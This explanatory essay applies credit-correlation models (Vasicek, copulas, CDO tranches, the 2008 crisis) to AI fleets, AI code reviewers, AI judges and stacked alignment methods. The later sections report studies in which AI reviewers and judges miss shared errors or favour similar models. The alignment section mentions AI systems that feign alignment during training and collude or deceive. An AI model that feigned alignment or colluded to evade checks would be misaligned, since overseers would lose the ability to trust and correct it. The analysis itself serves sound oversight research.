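Vasicek's mathematics applies to a fleet of copies of an AI model, each handling one case a day, just as it does to companies. The common factor Y is then how closely the day's inputs resemble the model's training data, so very unusual days have low values. The private part covers the details of the copy's own case and any randomness in its output, and the copy makes an error when its score falls below the threshold. With 10,000 copies, a 2% error rate and r = 0.05, the operator expects 200 errors a day on average, but gets 810 or more about once in three years.

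This reading assumes that one number can describe how unusual a day is, and that it affects every copy equally. But a new tax form might confuse the copies that do accounts without affecting those that read X-rays. Vasicek compared the one-factor formula with a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, which varied widely in size and depended on fourteen common factors. The formula fitted the tail of the simulated losses reasonably well. This supports using one factor in place of many, but it doesn't show that real defaults follow the formula, because the simulation generated its defaults from a model of asset values.

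The reading also assumes that the 2% error rate is known and that every error is equally costly. *A Generalized Single Common Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Kupiec, 2007) relaxed the second assumption for loans by letting both the amount at stake and the fraction lost vary. For AI, the cost per error could well rise on the same days as the error rate, if mistakes are hardest to undo on unusual days. The model would then understate the damage. It would also understate the damage if copies passed errors to one another, because it treats their errors as independent once Y is fixed.

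The assumption that Y follows a bell curve seems the hardest to defend. A bell curve suits a quantity that results from many small influences, but the inputs to an AI system may stay much the same for months and then change overnight, when a supplier alters a file format or a new kind of fraud spreads. The insurance firm with one very bad day in a hundred has a common factor that changes suddenly in this way.

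### The Gaussian copula

Vasicek's model covers whether a company defaults within one period but not when. J.P. Morgan's CreditMetrics, a widely used risk system from 1997, had the same limitation. It drew correlated random numbers from bell curves many thousands of times and counted the defaults in each draw. Banks that traded securities based on pools of loans also needed to model when defaults would happen, because the payments on those securities depended on the timing.

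David X. Li, who had studied actuarial science and statistics, found a way to model correlation. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the method came from research on married couples. Insurers who sold pensions covering both spouses had assumed that the two deaths were independent, but the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying (broken-heart syndrome). Three actuarial researchers, one of whom had taught alongside Li, modelled this link with a copula and found that accounting for it reduced the value of such pensions by about 5%.

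A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. It works on percentiles, so it can describe how the members' outcomes are related whatever each member's own distribution looks like. The Gaussian copula relates them in the same way as correlated bell curves. In Li's procedure, an analyst first uses market prices to estimate each company's chance of defaulting by any given date. A computer then draws a number from a bell curve for each company, with the chosen correlations between the numbers, and converts each number to a percentile. If a company's percentile is 7%, it defaults on the date when its estimated chance of having defaulted reaches 7%. Repeating the draw thousands of times gives a distribution of losses over the life of the security.

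Li showed that CreditMetrics had been using a Gaussian copula without calling it that. In hindsight, Vasicek's model is a one-factor version of the same copula. Rating agencies later used such models to grade CDO tranches, and international capital rules for banks draw on Vasicek's formula.

Li gives the example of a contract on five companies that pays a dollar if any of them defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent but 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, because the five then behave like one. Higher correlation makes it less likely that any company defaults and more likely that many default together. An analyst who sets the correlation too low will overstate the risk to the investors who bear the first losses and understate the risk to the senior tranche.

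Li wrote that the problem of joining the separate distributions "has no unique solution". Many copulas fit the same individual default rates and correlations. The Gaussian copula became dominant largely because it was simple, familiar and already built into CreditMetrics.

### Tail dependence

That choice matters most for extreme events. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) warned in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* that intuitions about correlation drawn from bell curves and closely related distributions can fail elsewhere. Two pairs of variables can have the same correlation but differ in how often both variables are extreme together. Tail dependence measures this difference. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) describe it in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* as dependence in the corner of a joint distribution. For failures, it is the limit of the chance that one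 member's score is among its worst values, given that another's is, as the cutoff for "worst" becomes more extreme.

Under the Gaussian copula, if one score is extremely bad, the chance that a second is equally bad shrinks to zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, for any correlation below 1. With r = 0.20, if one score is in its worst 1 in 50, the chance that a second one is too is 5.5%. For the worst 1 in 1,000, it is 0.7%. The chance falls because the gap between one member's score and the expected score of another widens as the first score gets worse. If one member scores −3, the expected score for another is only −0.6, a gap of 2.4. At −6 the gap is 4.8. *Modelling Dependent Defaults* (Frey and McNeil, 2001) calls such scores "asymptotically independent". This property makes the Gaussian copula a questionable choice for someone worried about mass defaults.

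The main alternative is the t copula. It starts with the same correlated bell-curve scores and multiplies all of them in a given period by the same random number, which is occasionally very large. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much this multiplier varies. The higher the setting, the closer the t copula comes to the Gaussian. With four degrees of freedom and r = 0.20, the chance that a second score is extreme when the first is levels off at about 13% instead of falling to zero. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, suggest reading the multiplier as a shock to every company's threshold, such as a cash shortage throughout the banking system. For an AI fleet, it could be a fault in a shared data feed that leaves every copy with less margin for error.

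For a large pool with a 2% failure rate and r = 0.05, the Gaussian copula puts the failed share in the worst 1 period in 1,000 at 8%. With the same r, a t copula with ten degrees of freedom puts it at about 23%, as high as the Gaussian copula gives for r = 0.20. Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler warned in *Copulas and credit models* that models based on hidden scores can therefore expose their users to considerable model risk.

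But this comparison holds the correlation between scores fixed, and the t copula also raises the correlation between failures, which an analyst with good records could detect. When Frey and McNeil instead gave four common models the same failure rate and the same correlation between failures, the models diverged only beyond the worst 1 period in 100. They concluded that the exact choice of model was of minor importance in practice. That may be fair for a lender planning for an ordinary recession, but the choice matters more to someone who fears the loss of half the pool. Babbs and Johnson compared three standard models in the same way, and the estimated chance of such a loss ranged from 0.04% to 0.11%.

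Hamerle and Rösch, in *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models*, also found that the wrong copula can do less harm than expected. The parameter estimates could be biased, but the loss forecast could still be adequate. This makes sense if the errors offset each other. An analyst who fits a Gaussian copula to failures that really follow a t copula with r = 0.05 may estimate a much higher r, and so get a roughly correct tail. This requires records that include some of the bad periods.

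## Why protection that relies on several failures not coinciding is fragile

Many protections work by making harm depend on several failures at once. The senior tranche of a CDO loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults, and an error by one AI model reaches the user only if the model that checks its work misses it. Independent failures rarely coincide, so the calculated risk can be very low. But if the correlation between failures is even modestly underestimated, the true risk can be many times larger than the calculated one.

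### Two failures at once

If two members of a pool each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation used for the ten loans. Two failures that each have probability p happen together with probability p² if they are independent and p if they are perfectly correlated. To get the probability for a correlation of ρ, we add a fraction ρ of the difference, p(1 − p), to p².

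| Each member fails | Both fail, ρ = 0 | Both fail, ρ = 0.01 | Both fail, ρ = 0.3 | Both fail, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.09% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.31% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. That term shrinks with the square of p, while the second shrinks roughly in proportion to p, so multiplying understates the joint failure rate by a larger factor as the members become more reliable. At ρ = 0.3, the true rate is 3.7 times the product for members that fail 10% of the time, and 300 times the product for members that fail 0.1% of the time.

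Correlation also limits how much a backup can help. Under the formula, once one member has failed, the other fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is never less than ρ. With ρ = 0.3, adding a backup can't bring the failure rate below 30% of what it was, however reliable both members are.

### Tranches

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with two bonds. Each promises to pay $1 and has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. An issuer pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim bears the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do.

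If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time, which makes it ten times safer than either bond. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond, while the junior claim's chance of failure falls from 19% to 10%. The two claims' chances of failure add up to 20% in both cases because the pool's average loss doesn't depend on correlation. A higher correlation only moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one.

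With a third bond, the pool can be split into three claims. If defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds themselves. With enough bonds, an issuer can turn most of a mediocre pool into top-rated securities. Coval and colleagues cite figures from the rating agency Fitch showing that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The rating of each claim depends on the correlation between defaults, which an agency can ignore when it rates companies one at a time.

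### Tranches made from tranches

An issuer can repeat the process with the riskier claims. Suppose it pools the junior claims from two separate two-bond pools, each with a 19% chance of failure. The new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time if they are independent. The issuer has turned two junior claims into a claim safer than the original bonds. A CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

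This calculation assumes independence twice, first within each pool and then between the pools. If the two junior claims had a correlation of 0.2, the new senior claim would fail 6.7% of the time, and if they always failed together, it would fail 19% of the time. Re-pooling was common before the crisis. Coval and colleagues quote figures from the rating agency Moody's showing that the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

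To see how much the ratings depended on the assumptions, they simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it did. As in Vasicek's model, each bond had a hidden score, and they set the correlation between scores at 0.20 for bonds in the same pool and zero for bonds in different pools. In each pool, the junior tranche bore losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way.

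Under these assumptions, an original middle tranche defaulted about 2% of the time and received the lowest investment-grade rating. The middle tranche of the second-layer CDO almost never defaulted and received a AAA rating.

With the other assumptions held fixed, raising the correlation within pools from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the expected payoff of the re-pooled middle tranche by 25%. Doubling the default rate to 10% instead cut it by 50% and lowered the tranche's rating from AAA to below the bottom of the scale. The same doubling reduced the expected payoff of the original middle tranche by 8% and that of the original senior tranche by 0.01%. Even a rise in the default rate from 5% to 7.5% took the re-pooled tranche from AAA to the BBB range, so an investor who had the correlation right could still have badly misjudged the risk.

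### Why the second layer magnifies errors

The middle tranches are narrow. Each default loses half the bond's value, so a pool of 100 bonds loses 6% of its value after 12 defaults and 12% after 24. Between those two points, the middle tranche goes from no loss to a total loss.

At the original default rate, the average middle tranche loses less than 1% of its value. The second-layer CDO holds 40 of these tranches from unrelated pools, so its own loss usually stays near that average, well below the 6% at which its middle tranche starts to lose money. When the default rate doubles, the average loss rises to roughly 8%. Diversification across the 40 pools still keeps the CDO's loss close to the average, but that average is now within the 6% to 12% range of losses that the CDO's middle tranche absorbs.

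The original senior tranche held up because it had a thick cushion and was large. It lost nothing until more than 24 of the 100 bonds defaulted, and the expected number was only 5, or 10 after the default rate doubled. It also covered 88% of the pool, so any loss that reached it was spread over a large amount of money. If 40 bonds defaulted, the middle tranche would be wiped out, but the senior tranche would lose only about 9% of its value. Its rating was more sensitive to the doubling than its payoff was, and fell from AAA to the A range, because the highest grades allow for so few defaults.

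The simulation treats the 40 pools as unrelated, which makes the re-pooled tranche look safer. Real mortgage pools all depend on national house prices, and tranching strengthens the effect of any shared factor. In Vasicek's model, the losses of a very large pool depend only on the common factor, so if two identical pools share that factor, their middle tranches fail at exactly the same values of it. The correlation between those tranches is then 1, even if the correlation between any two loans is only 0.01. Coval and colleagues describe the process as replacing diversifiable risk with systematic risk, which leaves holders of senior tranches much like someone who sells insurance against a slump.

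Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, applied the rating agencies' own criteria to products created from 2000 to 2007 and found a similar difference. They judged AAA ratings on tranches made directly from mortgages "not totally unreasonable", but could not justify AAA ratings on CDOs made from middle tranches. Some of these CDOs later suffered severe losses.

### AI that checks AI

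Programmers now use AI to write code faster than they can read it, so many teams have a second model review it. Suppose the writer gets 1% of tasks wrong and the reviewer misjudges 1% of them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, then 0.31% of tasks end with an undetected error, about 31 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

Such a reviewer misses 31% of the writer's errors, although it is wrong about only 1% of tasks overall. A team that tests it on a random sample of work will mostly see the 1% error rate. To measure the 31%, the team has to test it on tasks that the writer got wrong. If better models cut both error rates to 0.1%, the writer would make far fewer errors, but the reviewer would still miss 30% of them.

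Real reviewers can do much worse on the errors that earlier checks miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The best reviewer, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and still accepted 45% at high effort, the highest of the three levels tested. The cases were deliberately hard, and for 32 of the 55 the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product relies on AI review, so the result does not serve their commercial interest.

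*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) goes further, arguing that if the writer and reviewer come from the same model family, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that either one does. That would require a ρ close to 1, and *Broken by Default* (2026) provides evidence against it. In that experiment, models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be insecure, and they recognized the problem in 70. A model can evidently introduce a flaw while writing that it would recognize in review. The request to look for security problems was a strong hint, though, and a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that flagged everything would have caught all 89. The specification paper's better argument is that a reviewer that sees only the code has to guess what it was meant to do, and may guess as the writer did, whereas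 a written specification gives it something independent to check against.

### Judges that resemble the models they grade

AI judges also grade other models, and developers use the grades to rank models or to train them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a judge is too kind to models that make the same mistakes as it does. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions with a score called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

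(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average chance that two models give the same answer, based on the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap more. Unlike ρ, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A measure that recorded only right and wrong could not distinguish between two models that are always wrong in different ways.

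Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. Leaderboards often exclude the judge from the ranking to prevent favouritism, but this doesn't stop it from favouring other models that share its mistakes.

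In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 18 models from six families. Their measure gave extra weight to shared failures on easy questions, where difficulty can't explain the coincidence. The more of these failures a judge shared with a model, the more often it approved that model's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. They then combined three judges, giving less weight to those whose errors overlapped with one another's or with those of the model under review. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gained 3.4 points, so adjusting for shared errors added almost nothing.

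Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student model is trained on a weaker teacher model's answers and ends up outperforming it. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The team paired four small teachers with three larger students on 15 language tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the teachers after specialized training.

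Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Students also learned some things that were new to them, which a teacher that made the same mistakes could not have taught them. They scored 42% on questions that the teacher got right but that they would have got wrong even after training on correct answers.

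The third result is that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so dissimilar models may be harder to find among them. This held across 130 models, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend and drew the same implication for AI judges. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, they would need a reliable way to make a judge less similar without making it less capable, and no one has one.

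### Panels of AI judges

Many developers use several AI judges and take a majority vote to compensate for the faults of any single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

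The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

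Some of the correlation could come from hard questions, which any judge is more likely to get wrong. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. This keeps the correlation that comes from difficulty and removes the rest. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of it. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings that the models share and most people don't, which is harder to rule out. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7.

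More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. The best of the stable methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli also weighted the votes using Markowitz's portfolio mathematics, which closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

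Panels can still be useful when their members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for checking product data, some of them the same model with different prompts. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any single member. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt.

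The strongest models make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of their errors coincide. Hossain and colleagues tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-failure formula gives a similar ratio, 7.4, for two judges with that correlation and an 8% error rate.

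They also combined five weaker open-weight judges with six leading ones. This doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% on their own. As in Breiman's forests, lower correlation helped, but not enough to make up for weaker members.

The best choice of checker can also depend on the kind of mistake. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models on questions with misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority, and found that auditing a judge with another model from its family was not enough. The best auditor from outside the family depended on the type of cue. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead identifies cases in which a whole panel is likely to have missed a factual error, and has the ones the panel accepted checked against sources. Unlike another vote, a source can expose an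 error that every judge shares.

### Layers of alignment methods

Developers use alignment methods to make AI systems act as people intend. No single method is fully reliable, so safety researchers increasingly favour defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the benefit of stacking depends on the extent to which the protections fail for the same reasons. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten gives no more protection than using one.

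Protection that combines ten methods can be fragile even when the correlation between any two is tiny. Suppose that one case in a thousand defeats all ten methods, and that their failures are otherwise independent. All ten then fail together in at least one case in a thousand, which is ten million times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates. The correlation between any two methods is only about 0.009, so an engineer who compared them in pairs would probably conclude that they were independent.

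Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven general conditions under which a method might fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, systems that pretend to be aligned during training, and tasks for which judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Three of the methods take few extra resources to add to today's models: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three. These three methods fit into the same standard training process and depend on someone or something being able to recognize a good answer.

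Other methods share fewer causes of failure. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which may expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering adjusts how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. It is vulnerable to early deception but resists most of the conditions that could make debate fail, so the two could complement each other if developers can combine them. Both still depend on a system applying what it learned in alignment training to new situations, as do all the other methods except Scientist AI. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to adopt it.

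The comparison rests on judgment, and the paper describes it as exploratory. It does not estimate how often any of the conditions arises, and two methods vulnerable to the same condition can still fail in different cases. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for AI systems to solve. The text warns of deception and collusion among those systems, but the table lists the method as vulnerable to neither. It is therefore doubtful that iterated amplification belongs among the methods with the fewest weaknesses.

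Their advice to researchers doesn't depend on these details. They recommend giving priority to methods that fail for different reasons from the existing ones, often even over methods that fail less. When two failure rates differ, the chance that both methods fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a method fails 10% of the time. If a second method fails 5% of the time and its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, both fail together 3.8% of the time. If the second method instead fails 20% of the time but independently of the first, both fail together 2% of the time, even though the second method alone fails four times as often.

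## What failed in 2008 and how much of it was correlation

To rate a CDO made from mortgage securities, an agency had to estimate how likely those securities were to default together. Few such securities had ever defaulted, so the agencies had little evidence, and their estimates proved much too low. Investors in these CDOs lost hundreds of billions of dollars. But correlation was only part of what went wrong, because the agencies also misjudged how often mortgages would default, and many banks and funds had bought the securities with borrowed money.

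### How the agencies chose their numbers

Gary Witt, a statistician who helped run the CDO group at Moody's, described the group's method to the FCIC in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). From 2000 to mid-2005, the group modeled each pool of correlated bonds as a smaller number of independent bonds, and called that number the diversity score. For a large pool of similar bonds, the score could not exceed 1/ρ, so it was the same measure as the effective number.

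Witt considers a pool of 100 bonds worth $1 million each, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if the pool loses more than $30 million. If the pool counts as ten independent bonds of $10 million, at least four must default. The probability of that is about 0.1%, which puts the tranche two notches below the top rating. If the pool counts as twenty independent bonds, the probability of a loss to the tranche falls to about 0.003%, and the tranche is clearly AAA. If it counts as seven, the probability is about 0.4%.

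Under Moody's assumptions, a pool made up entirely of securities backed by subprime and similar mortgages could have a diversity score of at most 7. Subprime mortgages are loans to people with weak credit records. Moody's assumed a default correlation of 0.14 between any two of these securities, but only 0.03 between a subprime and a prime one. A large pool split evenly between the two types could therefore score about 12, even though a national fall in house prices would hurt both. Early CDOs typically scored 16 to 20 because they also held securities backed by credit cards, aircraft leases and other assets. As CDO managers concentrated on mortgages, the average score for CDOs made from middle tranches fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

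The correlations came from conversations with analysts who specialized in each type of security. Witt calls them "educated guesses" in his statement. In an FCIC interview, he said Moody's had no good model for estimating them, so its staff "made them up".

In June 2005 Moody's switched to a Gaussian copula and based its correlation estimates on more data. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the FCIC's report, the data covered the previous twenty years, when house prices were rising, few borrowers fell behind, and the unconventional mortgages that later filled the pools were rare. Moody's then raised its estimate for two securities if they came from the same region or shared a servicer (the firm that collects the payments), but made other technical choices that lowered it.

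For two subprime securities issued a year apart, the new correlation was 0.27. This isn't directly comparable with the old figure of 0.14, which was a correlation between defaults, while the new one was between hidden scores. At a 5% default rate, 0.27 between scores is equivalent to about 0.08 between defaults. The FCIC also found that Moody's treated mortgage securities as less correlated with one another than securities backed by credit cards or car loans. The gap can't have been large in every case, because Witt's statement lists 0.27 for subprime mortgages and 0.26 for credit cards. After the collapse, Moody's adopted a correlation two to three times higher.

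The agencies' division of labour made matters worse. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how separate groups evaluated mortgage securities and CDOs. At Moody's, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as given, looked up a default rate for each rating, and never examined the mortgages. If the mortgage group had rated a security too highly, for example because borrowers had committed fraud, the mistake passed into the CDO's rating.

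### House prices as the common factor

A homeowner who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, as long as the house is worth more than the debt. If its price has fallen below the debt, a sale won't cover the loan and no other lender will refinance it, so the owner is much more likely to default. The lender also recovers less from the house. A job loss is particular to one household, but house prices affect how many job losses end in default and how much lenders lose on each default.

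The rating agencies expected good loans in one region to offset losses in another. Witt says that Moody's models, like almost everyone else's, ruled out a large nationwide fall in house prices because none had occurred since the Great Depression, which people saw as a remote event that would not recur.

Spreading each mortgage security's loans across the country made the securities more alike. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, point out that the agencies gave better ratings to securities whose loans came from many regions. Each security already resembled the national market, and most contained loans made at about the same time. Issuers had removed much of the regional risk but left the systematic risk, so a CDO that pooled many of these securities had little left to diversify. A CDO would have gained some diversification by buying one security backed by California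 loans and another backed by Northeast loans.

Many CDOs also depended on the same securities. A CDO could take on a security's risk without owning it by selling a credit default swap, a contract that pays the buyer if the security fails. Such contracts turned $64 billion of subprime securities rated BBB (the lowest investment grade) into $140 billion of CDO collateral. An investor who bought several CDOs for safety might have bought exposure to one security several times.

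### Losses on one layer and on two

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities between 1999 and 2007. They estimated that investors would eventually write off $420 billion of the CDOs' original $641 billion value, or 65%.

The mortgage securities themselves did much better. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) covers nearly all US mortgage securities without government backing, worth more than $5 trillion. About 87% of them by value were rated AAA. By the end of 2013, these AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average, and those backed by subprime mortgages had lost only 0.42%. Subprime AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008, when lending was at its worst, still lost less than 0.7%. Securities of all ratings together lost 6.5%, so those rated below AAA must have lost roughly a third of their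 value.

Ospina and Uhlig conclude that AAA securities "did ok", by which they mean compared with the usual story of the crisis. Under Moody's tables, an AAA security can have an expected loss of up to 0.0055% over ten years. The 2.3% loss was about 400 times that, but far below 65%.

The difference comes from the second layer of pooling. Cordell and colleagues calculated the average cushion beneath each type of AAA security, meaning the share of its backing that could be lost before it lost anything:

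| AAA security | What backs it | Cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and near-prime mortgage securities | Mortgages | 6% |
| Subprime mortgage securities | Subprime mortgages | 23% |
| Junior AAA tranche of a CDO made from middle tranches | Mostly BBB subprime securities | 25% |

The thicker cushion helps explain why subprime AAA securities lost less than prime ones, even though subprime borrowers were riskier. BBB subprime securities had much less protection and became worthless once losses on the mortgages reached about 8%. In early 2007, most forecasts of those losses were between 3% and 5%.

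If mortgage losses reached 15%, the AAA subprime securities would lose nothing, because their cushion would absorb the losses, but the BBB securities would be worthless. Unlike the cushion above it in the table, the CDO's 25% cushion protects against losses on BBB securities rather than losses on mortgages. It would be ample if only a few BBB securities failed, but if mortgage losses passed 8% across the country, the BBB securities would all fail together and the CDO's AAA tranche would lose everything.

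About $299 billion of the CDOs were mainly of this kind. The others held mostly securities rated A or higher, which could withstand larger mortgage losses but still ranked below the AAA securities.

The CDOs' estimated losses exceed those on all the mortgage securities in Ospina and Uhlig's data, which came to less than $350 billion. The two economists left CDOs out of their study and remark that losses on such products only redistribute losses on the original securities. This is true for investors as a whole, but credit default swaps let several CDOs lose money on the same security, while the swaps' buyers gained. Some CDOs also held tranches of other CDOs, so adding up their write-downs counts some losses twice. These two effects probably explain much of the difference.

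### Correlation or default rates

The agencies may have assumed too low a correlation, too low a default rate, or both. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, doubling the default rate did twice as much damage to a re-pooled middle tranche as tripling the correlation between hidden scores. Witt blames the default rate, arguing that Moody's did not lower its standards for CDOs but that its models missed a steady decline in mortgage quality. He had a reputation to defend as a former manager of the group, but lending standards did decline.

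We can't tell from the crisis alone how much each error contributed. Suppose an agency expects an average default rate of 5% in a very large pool and sets the correlation between scores at 0.05. In Vasicek's model, at least a fifth of the pool would default in about 1 period in 9,000. That rises to about 1 period in 43 if the correlation is really 0.20, and to about 1 in 51 if the correlation is right but the average default rate is really 10%. The two errors make such a loss about equally likely, so seeing it once doesn't show which number was wrong.

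Over-optimistic forecasts of house prices would make both numbers too low. Cordell and colleagues cite a 2005 study by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, who judged that the cushions beneath BBB subprime securities suited a market in which house prices rose by 5% to 8% a year for the life of the loans. The analysts warned of downgrades if growth slowed to 5%. Buyers of these securities were therefore at risk even while house prices were still rising, which suggests an error in the expected losses as well as in the tail.

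Foote, Gerardi and Willen, in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), mainly blame the crisis on mistaken beliefs about house prices. They argue that investors understood how badly a large fall would hurt them but thought it very unlikely, and they mainly oppose the view that insiders knowingly sold bad loans to less-informed outsiders. Their account is easier to reconcile with a correlation error, because house prices were the common factor. A model can describe perfectly how each borrower would react to a national fall and still understate joint defaults if it assumes such a fall is very unlikely.

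### Ratings beyond the models

Agencies could also depart from their own models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 CDOs of various kinds issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. On average, the share of a CDO that the agency rated AAA exceeded the share its model supported by 12.1% of the CDO's value. The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest scores, the model supported a AAA share of 43% on average, and the agency granted 69%.

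An experienced manager or outside insurance might have justified an adjustment for a CDO, but neither these nor other protections explained the pattern of adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. The agency also departed from its own standard for how rarely an AAA tranche should default. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met that standard, while more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, the next grade down.

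This is good evidence that optimistic correlations were not the only reason for inflated ratings. Even with those correlations, the model would have supported fewer AAA ratings than the agency gave. But the adjustments can't explain most of the losses on the worst-performing CDOs, because an extra cushion of 12% doesn't protect a tranche when almost everything in the pool becomes worthless.

### Corporate loans and the copula

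Pools of corporate loans are a useful comparison because they don't depend directly on house prices. *Debt Correlations in the Wake of the Financial Crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017) estimated an average default correlation of 0.12 for the loans in these pools. The rating agencies had assumed 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it. With correlations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.12, a pool of any size is only as diversified as one with at most 100, 33 and 8 independent loans, respectively. The agencies had overestimated the benefits of diversification, and they corrected only a small part of the error after the crisis.

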